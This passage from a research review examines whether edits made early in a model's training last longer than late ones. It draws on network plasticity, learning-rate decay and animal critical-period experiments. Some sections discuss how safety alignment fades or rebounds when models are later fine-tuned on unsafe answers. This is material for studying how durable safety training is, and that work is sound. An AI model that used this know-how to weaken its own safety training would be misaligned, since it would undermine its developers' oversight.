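Starting weight decay at epoch 25 kept 72% of the gain with less than half the dose, while starting it at epoch 50 kept only 13% of the gain with 22% of the dose. The dose alone therefore does not explain the gain, and the window for weight decay seems to close sometime after epoch 25. The benefit of data augmentation depended much less on timing, so the window is specific to the method.

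When weight decay stopped after the first 50 epochs, the weights grew again, but the improvement in accuracy lasted. The weights ended up larger than in the networks that had weight decay from epoch 25 to 75, yet the network with early weight decay was more accurate. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that early weight decay steers the network towards a region with many good solutions, and that later training moves it within that region.

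If a penalty on sycophancy behaved the same way, the model's reliance on the sycophancy feature would grow back after the penalty ended, and only some indirect effect would remain. The benefit of weight decay was also easier to preserve. All of these networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, so losing the better generalisation would barely have reduced the training loss, whereas restoring a useful feature would reduce it.

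### Competition between two inputs

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) reproduced critical periods in linear networks trained at a constant learning rate, without the kind of plasticity changes that biologists use to explain critical periods in animals. They conclude that the depth of the network and the structure of the data are enough to produce critical periods.

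In a simple case, a network has to learn one feature and can get it from either of two inputs, A and B, just as two eyes see the same object. Each input has its own two-layer pathway. Let a and b be how much of the feature each pathway supplies, with a total of 1 needed. If the two layers of each pathway are equally strong, gradient descent gives

da/dt = 2a(1 − a − b)

db/dt = 2b(1 − a − b)

Each pathway grows in proportion to its current strength, so the ratio of a to b stays the same while both are learning. If both start at 0.01, both finish at 0.5.

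Suppose B cannot learn until A has reached 0.09. B is still at 0.01, so the ratio is nine to one, and when B starts learning again the pathways finish at 0.9 and 0.1. The short interruption has caused a permanent imbalance because A has removed most of the error B would have learned from. If the interruption comes after both pathways have reached 0.5, it changes nothing because there is no error left to learn from.

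Deeper pathways make the imbalance worse. With one layer per pathway, both pathways grow at the same speed regardless of their strength, so the same interruption leaves them at 0.54 and 0.46. With three layers, it leaves them at 0.975 and 0.025.

Kleinman and colleagues trained larger networks on several features at once. Blocking one pathway at the start led the other to learn all the features. Blocking it in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and blocking it late had almost no effect. In this model, each feature has its own critical period, which ends when the network has learned it.

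The network's outputs ended up the same because one pathway compensated for the other. Early timing determined where the network represented a feature but not whether it learned the feature. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports a similar effect in image networks with two inputs. Blurring one input early in training made the network rely permanently on the other, but reduced accuracy much less.

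In another experiment, Kleinman and colleagues blocked pathway B early in training and permanently prevented pathway A from learning one of the features. When B could learn again, it learned that feature and no others. The early block therefore had a lasting effect only on features that A had already learned. This result suggests that if developers suppress a useful feature and the model finds no substitute, the model will learn the feature once the suppression ends. The BERT experiment fits this account, since the effect of long suppression of the grammatical structure lasted after the model had found a competing strategy.

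The amount of later data matters too. Kleinman and colleagues trained networks to fill in the missing entries of a table with a complicated pattern, then of a table with a simpler one. When 2,000 of the second table's 10,000 entries were visible, long training on the first table permanently harmed the predictions of networks with more than one layer. With 3,000 or more visible, the harm disappeared. Early training had a lasting influence only when the later data were too sparse to determine the missing entries. Pretraining may contain enough text to establish whether a common feature is useful.

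### Finding the end of the window during a run

To use a critical period in practice, developers would need to recognise it without repeating the whole run many times. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, propose tracking how far the network's weights have turned away from their starting direction:

distance = 1 − cos(θ₀, θₜ)

where θ₀ is the list of all the weights at the start and θₜ is the list at epoch t. This distance grows quickly at first and then levels off. They plot it against time, with both axes scaled to run from 0 to 1, and fit a straight line to every five epochs. The critical period ends when the slope of that line falls below 45 degrees.

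The rule was tested on an image classifier that saw three randomly altered copies of each training image per epoch. In 200 versions of the run, the number of copies was cut to one at a different epoch each time. Epoch 24 gave the best compromise between accuracy and computing time, and the rule selected the same epoch from a single run. On five datasets, cutting the copies at the epoch the rule selected reduced training time by 49% to 66% and changed accuracy by between +1.0 and −2.4 percentage points.

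The rule saves computing time, but it is less convincing as a way to locate a critical period. Switching later than epoch 60 still gave slightly better networks, so the choice of epoch 24 was partly a judgement about how much computing time to spend. Because the time axis is scaled to the length of the run, planning a run twice as long doubles the slope at every epoch and moves the supposed end of the critical period later, even if the network has developed in the same way. The rule also gives one date for the whole network, but language models, for example, learn to represent evil characters long before they develop most of their final refusal direction.

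### Second languages and language models

People usually find a second language harder to learn after childhood, and adults who stop using their first language rarely lose it completely. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested whether language models show the same two effects. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models, each with about 130 million weights, on English and either German or Finnish. Some models alternated between the two languages from the start. Others finished one language before beginning the other, with the same amount of training on each.

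The models that started English late learned it at least as well as those that trained on it from the beginning. This was still roughly true when they first spent 48 epochs on the other language instead of six. The models also rapidly forgot their first language once training on it stopped. The longer training didn't prevent this, but mixing in some of the first language during the second stage did.

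Both human effects appeared only when the researchers deliberately made the models less plastic. For the second language, they used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for changing weights that were important for the first:

L = L₂ + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L₂ is the ordinary loss on the second language, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the first language, and Fᵢ is that weight's Fisher information. Models trained this way kept more of their first language and learned the second less well. Developers could try to protect an early edit in the same way, but the model would learn less well afterwards.

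Language models recovered from a late start, but image classifiers did not. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that modern models have enough spare capacity to remain adaptable. The type of early training probably matters as well, since much of what a model learns from German is useful for English, while a classifier trained on blurred images learns to ignore detail. The researchers also started the second language with a new optimiser. If that raised the learning rate again, it may have helped the models adapt, as it did in Pawlak's experiment.

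A small follow-up, *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, 2026), looked at the internal representations of a two-layer model. It does not settle the question, because every model started its second language at the same point and each condition had only one run. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses "critical" in a looser sense. It describes roughly steps 10,000 to 100,000 of Pythia's training as a critical learning phase because most of the benchmark improvement happens then. That does not imply that a disturbance in this phase would do permanent harm.

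### When later data support the early change, and when they don't

Two recent experiments on transformers found lasting effects of early training. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models with 135 million weights on abstract exercises. Each exercise listed instructions to add items to a stack or remove the top one, and the model had to give the final contents. Different models did the exercises at the start of pretraining, after 25%, 50% or 75% of it, or at the end. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to answer questions that require linking several facts.

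The course helped most at the start of training, less in the middle and not at all at the end. It was the same length each time and used its own optimiser, so the main run's falling learning rate did not weaken the later courses. The early gain also lasted through the most further training, and was present at every checkpoint tested over about 2.7 billion tokens of text. This is strong evidence that timing can matter in a language model. But the exercises probably helped by changing how the model learned from the text that followed, and nothing in that text worked against the skill.

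Missing data can also leave a lasting gap. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained small transformers on statements about distances and other geometric relations between cities. During pretraining, some models never saw a statement linking a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, and they formed two separate maps. Fine-tuning on the missing relations did not merge the maps well enough for the models to solve a new task involving both groups of cities. Training the models to copy the internal representations of a model with a single map did help, so the gap was at least partly repairable. The models that saw these relations only in fine-tuning probably also saw fewer of them in total, so it is hard to know how much of the problem was due to timing.

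Yang and Park's results also show why timing experiments need many runs. They trained 278 models on the full data, varying only the random seed. The models had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their accuracy on the new task after fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. With only one model per starting time, differences between seeds could easily look like a critical period.

These deficits come from information that was missing early on. An early edit that removes a useful feature is different, because the model can still learn that feature from later data. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), Li and Sreedhar studied what happens when later training works against early learning. A model with 11.5 million weights, trained on web text, learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", and got 94% of such cases right by step 925. The data still contained evidence for the correct rule, but by about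 step 3,500 the model chose "he" almost every time, because "he" is more common in the text overall.

Li and Sreedhar tried to save the rule by adding many extra examples before the point of collapse, but in all three runs this failed to protect it from later data that favoured something else. In one run, the model kept the rule while the extra examples lasted and lost it once they stopped. The smallest public Pythia models showed the same early rise and later collapse, but the pattern had disappeared by 410 million weights, so larger models may retain such rules better.

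## Loss of plasticity: are late edits harder to make or easier to undo?

A critical period could end because the network loses plasticity, meaning that after long training it learns new material less well than a fresh network would. This would make late edits harder to make. Forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before, would instead undo them. The evidence that ordinary pretraining causes plasticity loss in language models is modest. There is better evidence that these models become easier to disturb, especially once the learning rate has decayed.

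### Networks that stop learning

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave image classifiers thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, after training on 1,200 photographs. The tasks stayed equally difficult on average, so falling accuracy would mean the network was getting worse at learning. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a linear classifier, and some did worse.

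A second experiment ruled out forgetting as the cause. The researchers added new categories five at a time, up to 100, and kept training on the old ones. At first, the network did better than one retrained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

Plasticity loss can also occur when the task stays the same. In a reinforcement learning experiment, a simulated ant got better at walking for about 3 million time steps, then got worse, and after 20 million it failed every attempt. The ground stayed the same, but the ant's training data changed because in reinforcement learning the data depends on the agent's behaviour.

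Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline on the image tasks by continually replacing little-used units. Their method scores each unit by multiplying the size of its activation by the total size of its outgoing weights. It gives the lowest-scoring units new random input weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement barely disturbs what the network already does. In the last layer of one network, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates. Penalising large weights also helped. Plasticity loss is therefore avoidable, at least in these networks.

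Earlier research had found related problems. Ash and Adams, in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), studied training data that arrive in batches. A network that kept training as the data accumulated did significantly worse than one trained from scratch on all the data. Weight decay did not close the gap, but shrinking the weights and adding some fresh random ones did reduce it:

θ′ = λθ + γθ_init

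*When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) used λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1. Lee and colleagues used the same formula to make the partly damaged copies described in the section on relearning, so an operation that helps a network learn new things can also help a removal last.

Nikishin and colleagues introduced the term "primacy bias" in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and Harwani and Zheng later applied it to language models. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that plasticity loss could be the cause of primacy bias.

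### Four proposed mechanisms

A common type of unit outputs max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of its inputs. If a is negative for every input, the unit is dormant, because the slope is zero and gradient descent can't change its weights. *SingularClip* (2026) notes that the share of dormant units tends to grow when the data keep changing, which shrinks the network's usable capacity. Most units in the ant's network became dormant.

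**Growing weights.** Many networks normalise their activations, so multiplying the weights before the normalisation by a constant c leaves the output unchanged. The gradient becomes c times smaller while the weights are c times larger, so each step of ordinary gradient descent makes a relative change only 1/c² as large. Doubling the weights therefore cuts the effective learning rate to a quarter, or to a half with the Adam optimiser, which rescales each gradient by its recent size.

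The units in a layer can become so similar that the layer loses rank, meaning its activations vary in few independent ways. Dohare and colleagues measure rank by splitting the activations into independent patterns and counting how many of the strongest are needed to exceed 99% of the total strength. Patterns with strengths 10, 10 and 10 give a rank of 3, while strengths of 29.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a rank of 1. A low-rank layer gives later layers few independent patterns to use.

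**Sharp curvature.** Near a minimum of the loss, moving a weight by δ raises the loss by about ½hδ², where h is the curvature, or sharpness. Each step of gradient descent multiplies δ by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate, so training is stable only if h is below 2/η. A sharp minimum therefore requires a small learning rate. It also makes the network fragile, because the same change to the weights raises the loss more. When the learning rate falls, the limit 2/η rises and training can settle in a sharper minimum.

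### Two opposite predictions for a late edit

If networks become rigid, a late edit should be harder to make but also harder to undo. A toy model shows how these effects combine. Let r be how fast the network changes, and suppose an edit trains for time s, after which ordinary training works against it for time t. The share of the intended change that remains is

(1 − e^(−rs))e^(−rt)

The table sets t = 1 and compares an edit of fixed length (s = 1) with one that continues until it is 95% complete.

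| Speed r | Left after the fixed edit | Time to complete 95% | Left after the 95% edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 30 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 4.3 | 47% |
| 3 | 5% | 1 | 5% |

With a fixed amount of training, a rigid network barely learns the edit, a very plastic one soon loses it, and a network in between keeps the most. If developers can train until the edit works, a more rigid network takes longer to edit but retains the edit better afterward.

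An early edit would be most likely to last if the network were plastic during the edit and rigid afterwards, as in a critical period. If pretraining instead makes models easier to disturb, early edits aren't protected by later rigidity.

### Do language models become rigid?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran the most direct test in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models with 5 to 314 million weights (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on eight languages in rotation, switching every 5 billion tokens. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

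At first, most models got better at learning Vietnamese, as knowledge of the other languages carried over. Eventually all of them got worse. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of 5-billion-token blocks T before the decline begins in a model with P weights:

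T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts that the decline begins after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion weights, it predicts about 9 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model was pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens, so it would finish before the decline began. Apertus, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, would pass its predicted onset at about 10 trillion. These predictions are extrapolated from models more than 20 times smaller. The predicted onset is also only the point where the model's ability to learn stops improving, which comes before the model is any worse at learning than it was at the start of training.

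Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity without rotation, when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, which is closer to ordinary pretraining. The model with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens of the mixture to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at its first test, compared with 320 billion tokens of rotation.

No internal measurement consistently tracked the decline. In one layer of the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units became dormant, but the 12-million-weight model, which lost the most plasticity, had no steady rise in dormant units. In the 106-million-weight model, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles while learning got worse. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimiser before each language, so outdated gradient averages can't explain the loss either.

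Rigidity can appear much sooner in post-training. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then trained both versions by reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the 32-pass version averaged slightly higher across eight tests (10.0 versus 9.1), but it then gained only 4.9 points, while the 2-pass version gained 7.9. Excessive fine-tuning had a smaller effect on an 8-billion-weight model trained to use tools, lowering its final average from 53.8 to 52.5.

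The overtrained mathematics model's next-token predictions had become too concentrated. Their entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 after two passes. Reinforcement learning works by comparing a model's own attempts, so it has little effect when they are nearly all alike, as in Fel and colleagues' number puzzles once every attempt cheated. Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's behaviour by itself. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that it mostly reinforces solutions to problems the model can already solve, and that the model ends up able to solve fewer problems overall.

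Heavy fine-tuning on safe behaviour might therefore protect that behaviour from later reinforcement learning, but the same rigidity would make mistakes harder to correct. Heavy fine-tuning also may not protect against further supervised fine-tuning, which provides examples of the missing behaviour.

Liu and colleagues restored most of the lost plasticity by averaging the overtrained model's weights equally with the original model's, then resetting the neurons most responsible for the overtrained model's overconfidence. This lowered its average score to 5.4, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 17.5, slightly above the 17.0 of the model that had only two passes. A late model can therefore regain plasticity, but the repair removes part of what fine-tuning taught it, which could include a safety edit.

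### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-weight model. Pretraining on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion improved the base model, but after both versions were fine-tuned on conversations, the longer-trained one did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard tests. The paper found no such reversal in 7-billion-weight models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

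To find the cause, the researchers trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. A lower rate could sometimes prevent the damage, but the model then learned the new task less well.

Their theory uses a linear network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ improves predictions but also gives noise another way to do harm. With noise of variance γ² in each weight and layers of width d, learning the feature changes the loss after the noise by at least

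(2dγ² − σ)σ

If σ is below 2dγ², this is positive, so learning the feature makes the disturbed network worse. Longer pretraining adds weaker and weaker features, and eventually the fragility they add outweighs what they contribute.

The decaying learning rate may explain much of this fragility. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights of public checkpoints and measuring how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate decayed. At the same point, fine-tuning SmolLM3 also began to cause more forgetting and larger changes to the model's representations. The timing suggests a link, but Rofin and colleagues say they can't establish causation.

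Yano and colleagues support this explanation by directly comparing learning-rate schedules. Decay made their billion-parameter models two to three times as sharp, and sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71). Even after 2 trillion tokens, the model without decay did better after fine-tuning than any model with decay.

Learning rate decay may not be the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' smaller experiments, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, yet models with longer pretraining were still more fragile. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so these experiments don't fully separate the effect of decay from that of longer pretraining.

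These papers use "plasticity" in different senses. Rofin and colleagues call the sharper models more plastic because fine-tuning moves them further. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, call a model more plastic if it performs better after fine-tuning, which is also what Yano and colleagues mean by "adaptable". A model can move a long way and still end up worse, so a late edit might be easy to make but damage other abilities.

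Han and colleagues also show that developers can influence plasticity before they know which edits they will need. Raising weight decay in pretraining above the usual value of 0.1 improved results after fine-tuning across twelve tasks, including one on safety, sometimes despite a slightly higher pretraining loss. Stronger weight decay also lowered the rank of some attention weights, so lower rank does not always mean less plasticity. They measured how well the models learned safe behaviour, but not how long it lasted.

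### Do models spring back towards pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines the two predictions, arguing that pretrained models resist alignment and then rebound when later training pushes the other way.

One experiment tested resistance using three checkpoints saved while fine-tuning a model. Each was then trained on answers written by the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different answers, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier checkpoint's answers were easier to predict.

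The rebound experiment is more relevant to durability. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and ran a parallel experiment with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more of the good data started out better but deteriorated faster, and could end up worse than models trained on less. In the formula ge^(−kt), a larger initial change g also falls faster in absolute terms, but it drops below a smaller one only if its decay rate k is larger too. So if the models with more good data reliably end up worse, the heavier alignment itself made the change less durable. This differs from Liu and colleagues' result, perhaps because examples of the unwanted behaviour can change a model that reinforcement learning can't change.

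Rebound was stronger in larger models and after more pretraining. TinyLlama, for example, deteriorated faster at first after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2 trillion. Its checkpoints come from a single run, so they may also differ in learning rate and therefore in sharpness. The unsafe examples would also push any model towards unsafe answers, which makes it hard to tell a return to pretrained behaviour from new learning.

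Ji and colleagues explain rebound by the amount of data. They treat the model as a compressor with limited capacity for all its training text. When new data are added, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment text, the fit to the alignment text worsens about 1,000 times as fast. The derivation pools all the data, so it does not depend on the order of training. It would be a reason to add more safety data to pretraining, but not to add it earlier. The amount of data does not explain everything, since *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that some individual examples trigger much more reversion than others.

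### From changing tasks to one long run

The experiments with changing tasks are a poor guide to a single pretraining run. Dohare and colleagues needed many tasks to produce a severe loss of plasticity, and note that there may be no loss over a small number. A language model usually trains in only a few stages, each on fairly uniform text. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' experiment with a constant mixture is closer to pretraining, but their learning rate didn't decay, and they describe the effect of plasticity loss as relatively small.

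Pawlak's experiment showed that small steps late in training can make a model look rigid until the learning rate rises again. Fine-tuning uses its own learning rate, but the sharpness that built up during learning-rate decay remains. Fine-tuning may therefore disturb the model more than it would have before the decay, even at the same learning rate.

The finished model has that fragility regardless of when the edit was made. An edit made halfway through pretraining also goes through the learning-rate decay, so editing early would not by itself avoid the problem. Developers could shorten the decay or fine-tune at a low learning rate, but they can't control the learning rate that others use on a released model.

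No experiment here applied the same safety edit at several stages of training and measured separately how strongly it took hold and how fast it faded. Researchers could run the branching experiment proposed in the first section on SmolLM3 and Apertus, which have public checkpoints from before and after the decay. Edits made after the decay should fade faster if sharpness is the main influence, but take hold more weakly and fade more slowly if rigidity is.

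## Developmental windows in animals

Neuroscientists often apply the same temporary disturbance to animals of different ages, end it, and test the animals weeks or months later. Such experiments are still rare for language models. In several of the animal experiments, the disturbance caused lasting harm when it occurred early in life but not in adulthood. But some early disturbances have no lasting effect, and some developmental windows can reopen, so the animal evidence does not support a general rule that early changes last.

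### Closing one eye

In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eyelid of newborn kittens shut, just before the eyes would normally open. Kittens suit this work because their visual system resembles that of primates, as Mitchell (2025) explains in *My 50 Year Odyssey to Develop Behavioral Methods*. Months later, Hubel and Wiesel reopened the eye and recorded from single neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes.

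Most of these neurons normally respond to both eyes, though not equally. *Neural circuits for binocular vision* describes how Hubel and Wiesel sorted them into seven groups. Neurons in group 1 respond only to the eye on the opposite side of the head, those in group 7 only to the eye on the same side, and those in group 4 about equally to both. Closing one eye shifted the neurons towards the groups that favour the open eye. More than 98% of them did not respond to the eye that had been closed, according to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*. The kittens also saw very poorly with that eye. The open eye served as a control within each animal, because both eyes were at the same stage of development.

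*Against cortical reorganisation* reports that the balance between the eyes changed far less when Hubel and Wiesel repeated the procedure in an adult cat. *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult*, a review of research on lazy eye, reports no detectable effect in adults. It describes a window that opens suddenly near the start of a kitten's fourth week. Kittens remain highly susceptible from the sixth to the eighth week, and the window closes after the third month.

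Closing both eyes from birth did less damage, and more than half of the neurons still responded to both eyes. When Hubel and Wiesel covered the eyes alternately, so that the two never saw at the same time, nearly every neuron came to respond to only one eye. They proposed that the eyes compete for neurons, much like the two pathways in Kleinman and colleagues' linear networks. But competition explains only part of the effect. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025) point out in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* that in mice, responses to the eye on the opposite side weaken equally whether researchers close only that eye or both. Only responses to the eye on the same side depend on what the other eye sees.

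### Critical and sensitive periods

Gorzek and Trachtenberg distinguish critical periods, in which experience changes the brain permanently, from sensitive periods, which last longer and cause changes that later experience can reverse. People can learn a new language well into adulthood, but those who never heard certain speech sounds early in life permanently lose the ability to tell them apart. Other neuroscientists use the terms more loosely and often write "sensitive period" even when the effects last into adulthood.

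The difference between sensitive and critical periods matters to a developer choosing when to edit a model. If ge^(−kt) is the change that remains after time t, an edit made in a sensitive period has only a larger initial change g, while one made in a critical period also has a decay rate k near zero once the window has closed.

### How a window opens and closes

In the standard account, which the neuroscientist Takao Hensch helped to develop, experience can't reshape the visual cortex until its inhibitory neurons mature. The most important are PV cells, fast-firing neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin and quieten their neighbours by releasing the chemical GABA.

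Much of the evidence comes from experiments that shifted the window. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* reports that deleting a gene needed to produce GABA can delay the window permanently, while benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen GABA's effect, can open it early. *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome* reports that closing one eye has no effect on the balance between the eyes in mice without the gene, but that benzodiazepines restore this plasticity. So two animals of the same age can be at different points in the window. The same is probably true of two language models at the same training step, since the step at which a feature forms depends on details such as batch size.

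As PV cells mature, a mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net forms around them and restricts further rewiring. In *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation*, Carulli and Verhaagen (2021) conclude that critical periods in several brain areas close only once these nets have formed.

Gorzek and Trachtenberg agree that the window closes, but they argue that it has no delayed opening because vision shapes the cortex from the moment the eyes open. They argue that earlier researchers missed this because they measured the balance between responses to the two eyes. If researchers close the eye opposite the recorded hemisphere during a mouse's first week of vision, responses to that eye develop almost normally, but responses to the open eye fail to strengthen as they should. The balance does not shift towards the open eye, so the usual measure misses the effect.

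They also doubt that benzodiazepines simply bring the window forward, because the treated mice do not develop normal neurons for combining the two eyes' images. They think inhibition stabilises changes that experience has already made. The window closes when the synapses that bring signals into the cortex lose the receptors they need to change. Other synapses in the cortex remain plastic, so the animal can keep learning without disturbing its basic vision.

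They add that the score has little to do with how well an animal sees. A neuron that responds almost entirely to one eye can still be normally sensitive to depth, and the severity of a lazy eye does not correspond to the size of the shift in balance between the eyes. A change in an internal measurement therefore can't replace a test of what the animal can do, just as a probe result can't replace a test of a language model's behaviour.

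### Silencing brain circuits for a fixed time

Closing an eye changes the input to the brain. More recent experiments act directly on chosen neurons, so they more closely resemble ablating or steering a feature.

In the closest parallel to a timed ablation, neuroscientists at Columbia University temporarily reduced activity in part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, in mice. This part sends signals to the prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory and switching between rules. The researchers gave the mice an engineered receptor that lets a drug inhibit the neurons there. They injected the drug twice a day for 30 days, either in adolescence or in adulthood, and tested the mice 40 days after the last injection. Control mice received the same drug but had a fluorescent protein in place of the receptor.

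One test measured how many days the mice took to learn a working-memory task. The other measured how many trials they needed to switch from a rule based on smell to one based on texture, or the reverse.

| Days after birth when silenced | Day of test | Days to learn the memory task | Trials to switch rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50 | 90 | 7.1, against 5.4 in controls | 15.1, against 10.6 in controls |
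| 90 to 120 | 160 | 7.4, against 7.3 in controls | 10.8, against 12.4 in controls |

Silencing the thalamus in adolescence impaired performance on both tests, but silencing it in adulthood did not. The adolescent group learned the first rule normally, so the mice had no general difficulty with learning. Recordings from brain slices showed that the drug suppressed thalamic neurons about as strongly at both ages, so weaker suppression in adults is unlikely to explain the difference.

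The evidence for a window is much stronger for switching rules than for the memory task. Only 16 adult mice did the memory task, and the 95% confidence interval for their deficit runs to about three days in either direction, so they could have had a deficit as large as the 1.7 days found after adolescent silencing. For switching rules, silencing in adults probably added less than one trial, compared with 4.5 after adolescent silencing.

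Mice whose thalamic input to the prefrontal cortex was silenced in adolescence also ended up with 43% fewer thalamic neurons connected to it. The reduction had already reached 39% by day 35. In *Adolescent Thalamoprefrontal Inhibition Leads to Changes in Intrinsic Prefrontal Network Connectivity*, Petersen, Raudales and colleagues (2024) later silenced these connections only from day 20 to day 35 to study what happens inside the prefrontal cortex during adolescence.

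Stimulating the thalamus during the rule-switching test still reversed the behavioural deficit in adults, with affected mice doing as well as controls. The benefit did not carry over to a second test ten days later. The stimulation changed behaviour only while it was active, as steering does in a finished model.

*Mature parvalbumin interneuron function in prefrontal cortex requires activity during a postnatal sensitive period* reports that silencing PV cells in the prefrontal cortex from day 14 to day 50 also left mice worse at switching rules as adults. Comparable silencing in adulthood had no lasting effect.

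But silencing neurons at a young age is not always enough to cause lasting harm. In *Chronic hM4Di-DREADD-Mediated Chemogenetic Inhibition of Forebrain Excitatory Neurons*, researchers silenced excitatory neurons throughout the forebrain in male mice from day 28 to day 40. When they tested the mice two months later, they found no change in anxiety or despair. This experiment differs from the thalamic one in the neurons silenced, the length of treatment and the behaviours tested, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result.

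### Stimulating circuits, and effects that appear late

Bitzenhofer, Pöpplau and colleagues (2020), in *Transient developmental increase of prefrontal activity alters network maturation*, raised activity instead. They made 20% to 30% of the excitatory neurons in one layer of the prefrontal cortex sensitive to blue light, then shone blue light through the skulls of newborn mice from day 7 to day 11. The mice received 180 three-second pulses a day, or 45 minutes of light over the five days, according to the final version of the paper, which Pöpplau (2021) reprints in the dissertation *Maturation of prefrontal circuitry in relationship to behavioral abilities*. Control mice received light of a colour that did not activate the neurons.

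At day 21, the stimulated mice showed a weaker preference than controls for being near their mother. Between days 36 and 40, they made more errors in maze tests of working memory. Their movement and anxiety were normal, so neither explains the errors.

The effects of the early stimulation on the brain changed over time. Immediately afterward, the affected neurons had unusually long dendrites, the branches that receive signals, about as long as those of control mice nearly two weeks older. By days 23 to 25, this difference had disappeared and most measures of brain activity looked normal. Another difference appeared only at days 38 to 40, when the prefrontal cortex responded to stimulation with weaker gamma oscillations, fast rhythms that accompany working memory. Bitzenhofer (2023), in *Gamma oscillations provide insights into cortical circuit development*, links the delay to the fact that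 the circuit generating these rhythms matures only weeks after the early stimulation.

The formula ge^(−kt) can't describe such an effect, because it can only represent a change that shrinks. An edit made early in pretraining might similarly seem to have no effect until the model develops an ability that depends on the edited feature. A test soon after the edit would then miss its benefits and side effects.

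Bitzenhofer and colleagues stimulated another group from day 12 to day 16 and found only mild effects on adult brain activity. They concluded that the earlier days are particularly sensitive. The comparison is weaker than the one for the thalamus because they report brain recordings for the later group but no behavioural tests. They also compared each group only with its own controls. Early stimulation significantly reduced the strength of the rhythm but not its frequency, while later stimulation changed its frequency but not its strength. The effects differed with age, but this is not clear evidence that the window had closed by day 12.

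Timing can also matter for treatments meant to help. *Resolving and Rescuing Developmental Miswiring in a Mouse Model of Cognitive Impairment* reports on mice with a combination of genetic and environmental risk factors for psychiatric illness. Giving them the antibiotic minocycline in their first week restored the structure and activity of their prefrontal circuits, and Bitzenhofer's review adds that it rescued their cognitive abilities. Later treatment did not rescue their behaviour. In these mice, overactive immune cells probably remove too many synapses, and minocycline makes those cells less active. If so, late treatment may fail because the synapses are already gone, even if the brain is still plastic.

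### Reopening a closed window

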